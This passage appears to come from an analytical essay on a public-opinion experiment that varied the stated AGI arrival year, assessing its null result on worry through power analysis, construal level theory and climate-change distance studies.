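The press release gives similarly conflicting accounts of when people expected automation. It says in one place that the texts did not "meaningfully alter" people's views on when job losses would occur, and in another that people who had read about rapid AI progress predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner. Both could be true if the change was small, and Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn". But neither statement includes the most important comparison, which is between the dates given by the 2026 group and those given by the 2060 group.

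### Why the null result depends on the manipulation check

If the 2026 text and the 2060 text both led people to expect automation two years sooner than the control group did, the two groups would expect it at the same time, and we would have no reason to think one should be more worried. The experiment would then have tested whether *reading* an early date causes worry, but not whether *expecting* one does.

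The estimates of when AI would automate jobs are an imperfect manipulation check. A participant could accept that transformative AI will exist in 2026 and still think that unions, regulators and cautious employers will protect most jobs until 2050. That person's expected date for the technology would have changed, but their answer about jobs would not. It would be better to ask when the technology will exist and, separately, when it will replace workers.

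Checking that people remember the text also isn't enough. In a large psychology experiment, Calderon and colleagues asked participants to imagine everyday activities taking place either tomorrow or next year, and later asked them which it had been. This comprehension check works for an imaginary task because participants don't have to believe anything. But someone can remember that a text gave the year 2026 and still think the text was nonsense.

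### Dividing the effect on worry by the effect on dates

If a text changes both the date people expect transformative AI and how worried they are, researchers can divide its effect on worry by its effect on the expected date to estimate how much a one-year change in that date changes worry. Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate. The next table shows the calculation for an invented case in which people who read the 2026 text are 0.03 standard deviations more worried than those who read the 2060 text (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.14).

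| Gap between the two groups' expected dates | Extra worry for each decade earlier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.015 | −0.04 to 0.07 |
| 5 years | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.28 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | −0.8 to 1.4 |
| None | Impossible to calculate | – |

The effect on worry is the same in every row, but how to interpret it depends on how far apart the texts left the two groups' expected dates. A gap of 20 years would make the experiment good evidence that dates have little effect on worry, while a gap of only one year would make it almost no evidence either way. The real intervals would be wider than those shown, because researchers would also have to estimate the gap.

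This calculation assumes that the text affects worry only by changing when people expect automation, which is doubtful when the comparison is with the control group. Suppose a text makes people expect automation two years sooner and raises worry by 0.10 standard deviations, but all the extra worry comes from reading about nurses and teachers losing their jobs. The division would give a large effect, 0.5 standard deviations of worry per decade, even though the change in expected date caused none of the extra worry. Comparing two texts that differ only in the date mostly avoids this problem, since both mention the nurses and teachers.

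People may also react in opposite directions. Suppose that 60% of readers move their dates five years earlier and the other 40%, annoyed by what they see as hype, move theirs five years later. The average shift is then one year earlier. If the first group's worry rises by 0.02 for each year they move and the second group's doesn't change, average worry rises by 0.06. Dividing the average change in worry by the average shift in dates gives 0.06 per year, three times the true effect in the first group. This calculation also treats every year alike, although moving from 2036 to 2026 might matter far more than moving from 2096 to 2086.

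Two recent experiments show that the first assumption can fail badly. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about what their own life would be like if a policy risk came true. One experiment was about cuts to science funding and the other about cyberattacks on satellites, and together they had about 1,900 participants. Some people co-wrote a story about the risk, some read a story by an expert, and others co-wrote something unrelated, such as a story about meeting a celebrity. The researchers measured how close the risk felt to people's own lives and how much they supported policies to address it. The first two columns of numbers are effects in standard deviations, and the last is calculated from them.

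| Topic | Co-writing compared with | Effect on closeness | Effect on policy support | Support divided by closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Science funding | Reading a story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Satellites | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Satellites | Reading a story | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.42 |

The ratio in one satellite row is nearly double the ratio in the other. They would be roughly equal if closeness were the only thing that changed policy support and always had the same effect. Subtracting the rows shows that reading the expert's story made satellite attacks feel about 0.52 standard deviations closer than unrelated writing did, but raised policy support by only about 0.13. Co-writing must have changed people's minds partly in some way other than making the attacks feel closer, perhaps by teaching them how much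 they depend on satellites.

The effect on policy support was much larger for satellites than for science funding, which is harder to interpret. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected this difference because satellite security is less politically divisive, but in the second experiment they also replaced their two policy-support questions with seven that were more sensitive. Still, people can clearly feel much closer to a risk without changing their policy views nearly as much.

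### How small an effect the experiment could have missed

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant effect if there is a real one of a given size. Comparing two groups of about 610 people gives 80% power for an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, which would put about 56% of one group above the other group's median, instead of 50%. Power falls to about 40% for an effect of 0.10 and 14% for 0.05.

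An effect large enough to matter could easily be smaller than 0.16. Among AI safety leaders, the correlation between AGI dates and risk estimates was −0.25. Even if this correlation arose entirely because dates affect risk estimates, and the public's worry responded to dates in the same way, expecting AGI one standard deviation sooner would raise worry by only 0.25 standard deviations. If people who read the 2026 text then expected AGI 0.3 standard deviations sooner than those who read the 2060 text, the two groups' worry would differ by only 0.075 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.25).

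Menon and Zhang's experiment had about a one in four chance of detecting a difference that small. An 80% chance would require about 2,800 people in each group. The null result is therefore good evidence that reading a near date doesn't have a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a link as strong as the one among AI safety leaders.

### Disbelief, firm views or a small effect

The simplest explanation is that people didn't believe the near dates. In March 2024, 2026 was less than two years away. In the press release, the researchers suggest that 2060 seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption, though the release also notes that the design did not test the credibility of expert forecasts. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), near dates might seem absurd because people tend to underestimate exponential growth and so find forecasts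 of rapidly accelerating AI unrealistic. If disbelief was the problem, the same experiment might work better now that AI is more capable and its developers talk openly about automating AI research.

Disbelief doesn't fit easily with earlier surveys, however. In 2023, Americans who told the Sentience Institute when they expected AGI gave a median estimate of only two years. Anyone who meant that answer seriously would have found 2026 unsurprising, so the 2026 text could not have moved their expectations earlier. The 2060 text would have moved them later, yet it was the one that raised worry. But those survey answers were probably loose guesses, and people may expect actual job losses much later.

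Menon and Zhang's word "stubborn" suggests that people already had firm views. This is plausible for views about their own jobs, which they know far better than AI experts do. In Sweden, 85% of people thought that jobs like theirs would still be done mainly by humans over the next ten years. It is less plausible for views about AGI in general, which most people have thought little about. In *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) found that many households have no expectation about key economic variables until someone asks for one. These people change their answers more in response to new information, but the change is less likely to last.

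If expectations about AGI work the same way, reading a text could quite easily change when the public expects it to arrive, but the change might fade within weeks. Similarly, in the As-If Machine experiments, co-writing a story made science funding feel 1.09 standard deviations closer than unrelated writing did among people who knew little about it, compared with 0.52 among people who knew more. An experiment on AGI dates should therefore ask people beforehand whether they have ever thought about when AGI will arrive, and survey them again later.

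The remaining possibility is that people's expected dates changed but had little effect on their worry. The 2060 result gives this some support. Anyone who was 30 or older in March 2024 will be at least 65 by the end of 2060, so job losses that begin then would barely affect most participants' own careers. People who thought carefully about when AI might take their job should have found the 2060 text almost reassuring. Participants may instead have reacted to the idea of AI replacing workers and paid little attention to the year.

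If participants disbelieved what they were told or already held firm views, the 2026 and 2060 groups would have given similar dates for automation. If dates have only a small effect on worry, the groups would have given different dates but been similarly worried. Menon and Zhang's data could separate these explanations, but neither the abstract nor the press release compares the dates the two groups gave.

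The lack of any change in policy support is easier to explain because it fits earlier work. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) describes three experiments in which Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation, but this didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. A person can worry more about losing their job and still distrust government retraining schemes, so policy support is a poor measure of worry.

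### The theory that near events seem more concrete

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that people think about psychologically distant things abstractly and near things concretely. Someone who expects AI to take their job next year might picture telling their family and missing a rent payment, while someone who expects it in 2060 might think vaguely about "the future of work". If concrete threats are more frightening, a nearer date should cause more worry. Trope and Liberman also argue that the kinds of psychological distance are connected, so an event closer in time may also seem more likely and more personal.

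The first step of this argument has held up badly. In a famous 1998 experiment, 32 people imagined doing everyday activities either tomorrow or next year and chose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the concrete description was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often, a very large difference of 0.92 standard deviations.

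Calderon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,941 people, as part of a project across 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. They found a difference of 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.16). The effects of spatial distance and likelihood, which they tested on other participants, were even closer to zero. Social distance seemed to have the opposite of the predicted effect, but this disappeared once they allowed for some descriptions being more positive than others.

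If nearness makes AGI seem only 0.08 standard deviations more concrete, and half of that effect carries over to worry, the effect on worry would be 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 10,000 people in each group. On this evidence, construal level theory gives little reason to expect that changing the year in a short text would noticeably affect how much people worry.

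There are two reasons not to dismiss a link between dates and worry on these grounds. First, the difference between tomorrow and next year is tiny compared with the 34 years between 2026 and 2060, and painting a room isn't frightening at either date. Second, people can have reasons to worry about early AGI that don't depend on abstract thinking. They may expect to be alive when it arrives, or think researchers won't have had time to make it safe.

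### Experiments that changed the date of climate change

Climate researchers have studied the effects of near and distant dates for longer than AI researchers have. In *Here and now, there and then*, Rickard, Yang and Schuldt (2016) used "departure dates", after which a place's climate will be unlike anything in its recorded past. People in New York State and Singapore read about life in either New York City or Singapore after a departure date of 2020, 2047 or 2066. The effects depended on participants' politics and where they lived, and some of the largest were on policy support among American conservatives.

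According to the University of Maine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions*, those conservatives supported climate policy most after reading about New York in 2066, the nearest place but the furthest date. Rickard had thought that 2020 might seem the most compelling date but might also make people feel helpless. A distant date, 2060, also did best in Menon and Zhang's experiment, and distant dates may have been easier to believe in both. But the climate result comes from one political group in one country, and researchers who look at many subgroups will often find a surprising result by chance.

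Wording can change how near the same date feels. In London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change*, David Faro describes experiments he ran with Özlem Tetik that compared phrases such as "by 2030" with "within seven years". People consistently felt that threats were closer when they read how much time was left. In a field experiment with about 20,000 online news readers, a headline about drought "within seven years" got 25% more engagement than one giving the year. In another experiment, people were more likely to donate to protect an endangered species when they read how much time was left before it might go extinct.

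Menon and Zhang's texts gave calendar years, which may be a weak way to make AI feel close, so "in two years" might have had more effect than "2026". Both drought headlines gave the same date, so any difference in how people responded came from how near the drought felt. A manipulation check in which people only estimate a year would miss a change in that feeling. But clicking on a headline isn't a direct measure of worry, and curiosity might explain some of the extra clicks.

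Other attempts to make climate change feel closer have had mixed results. *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* found that messages presenting climate change as closer in time or as affecting people like the reader had inconsistent effects on how distant it felt. A press release in Lab Manager describes a review in which 25 of 30 studies did not show that reducing psychological distance increased climate action.

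With only five successes in 30 studies, an effect large enough for most of them to detect is unlikely, but closeness could still have a small effect. If each study had a 20% chance of detecting a small effect, we would expect 24 of the 30 to fail. If there were no effect, we would expect one or two to succeed by chance. Five is slightly more than that, although journals' preference for positive results could account for the extra ones.

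The reviewers also concluded that many people already see climate change as happening here and now, which leaves little room to make it feel closer. The same may be true of Americans who already expect AGI within a few years.

Surveys about climate change have the same problem as surveys about AI. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* notes that much of the evidence linking closeness to action is correlational, and that researchers caution against assuming that making people feel closer to climate change would lead them to act. People may feel closer to climate change because they already care about it.

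### Job loss is a different danger from extinction

Menon and Zhang did not measure views on extinction or loss of human control, and no published experiment appears to have randomly varied when people expect AGI and then measured their concern about either. Hoes and Gilardi varied whether headlines were about catastrophe, and the talk in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* presented arguments about danger, but neither study gave different people different dates for AGI's arrival. Fossett (2026) registered a trial on beliefs about technological progress, *Anticipating AI*, that was due to finish in September 2026. Its design is confidential, but the title suggests that it studies what people choose to learn rather than their fears.

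The date could matter less for worry about extinction than for worry about jobs. A 50-year-old can safely ignore job losses in 2060, but not an extinction that would kill their children. If a near date doesn't increase worry even about jobs, where the year clearly matters to people personally, it may increase worry about extinction even less. Existential risk also seems to be a weak subject for persuading people. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death. But they compared subjects, not dates, and measured whether a message might lead people to act, which can differ from how worried it makes them.

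The date could also matter more for extinction than for job losses. Someone who thinks an early AGI would be harder to control should raise their estimate of the conditional risk as well as their worry. Early automation also leaves workers less time to prepare, but the stakes are smaller and governments can compensate people afterwards, which is impossible after extinction.

An experiment on this would need to ask about conditional risk and worry separately. It would also need texts that give different dates without misleading anyone. The 2023 AI Impacts survey provides two such dates, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Both are real estimates from the same group of experts for nearly the same milestone, so participants would have little reason to trust one more than the other. But neither date is near, so the experiment could show whether people worry more when told 2047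 than when told 2116, but not whether they would be more frightened if told 2028.
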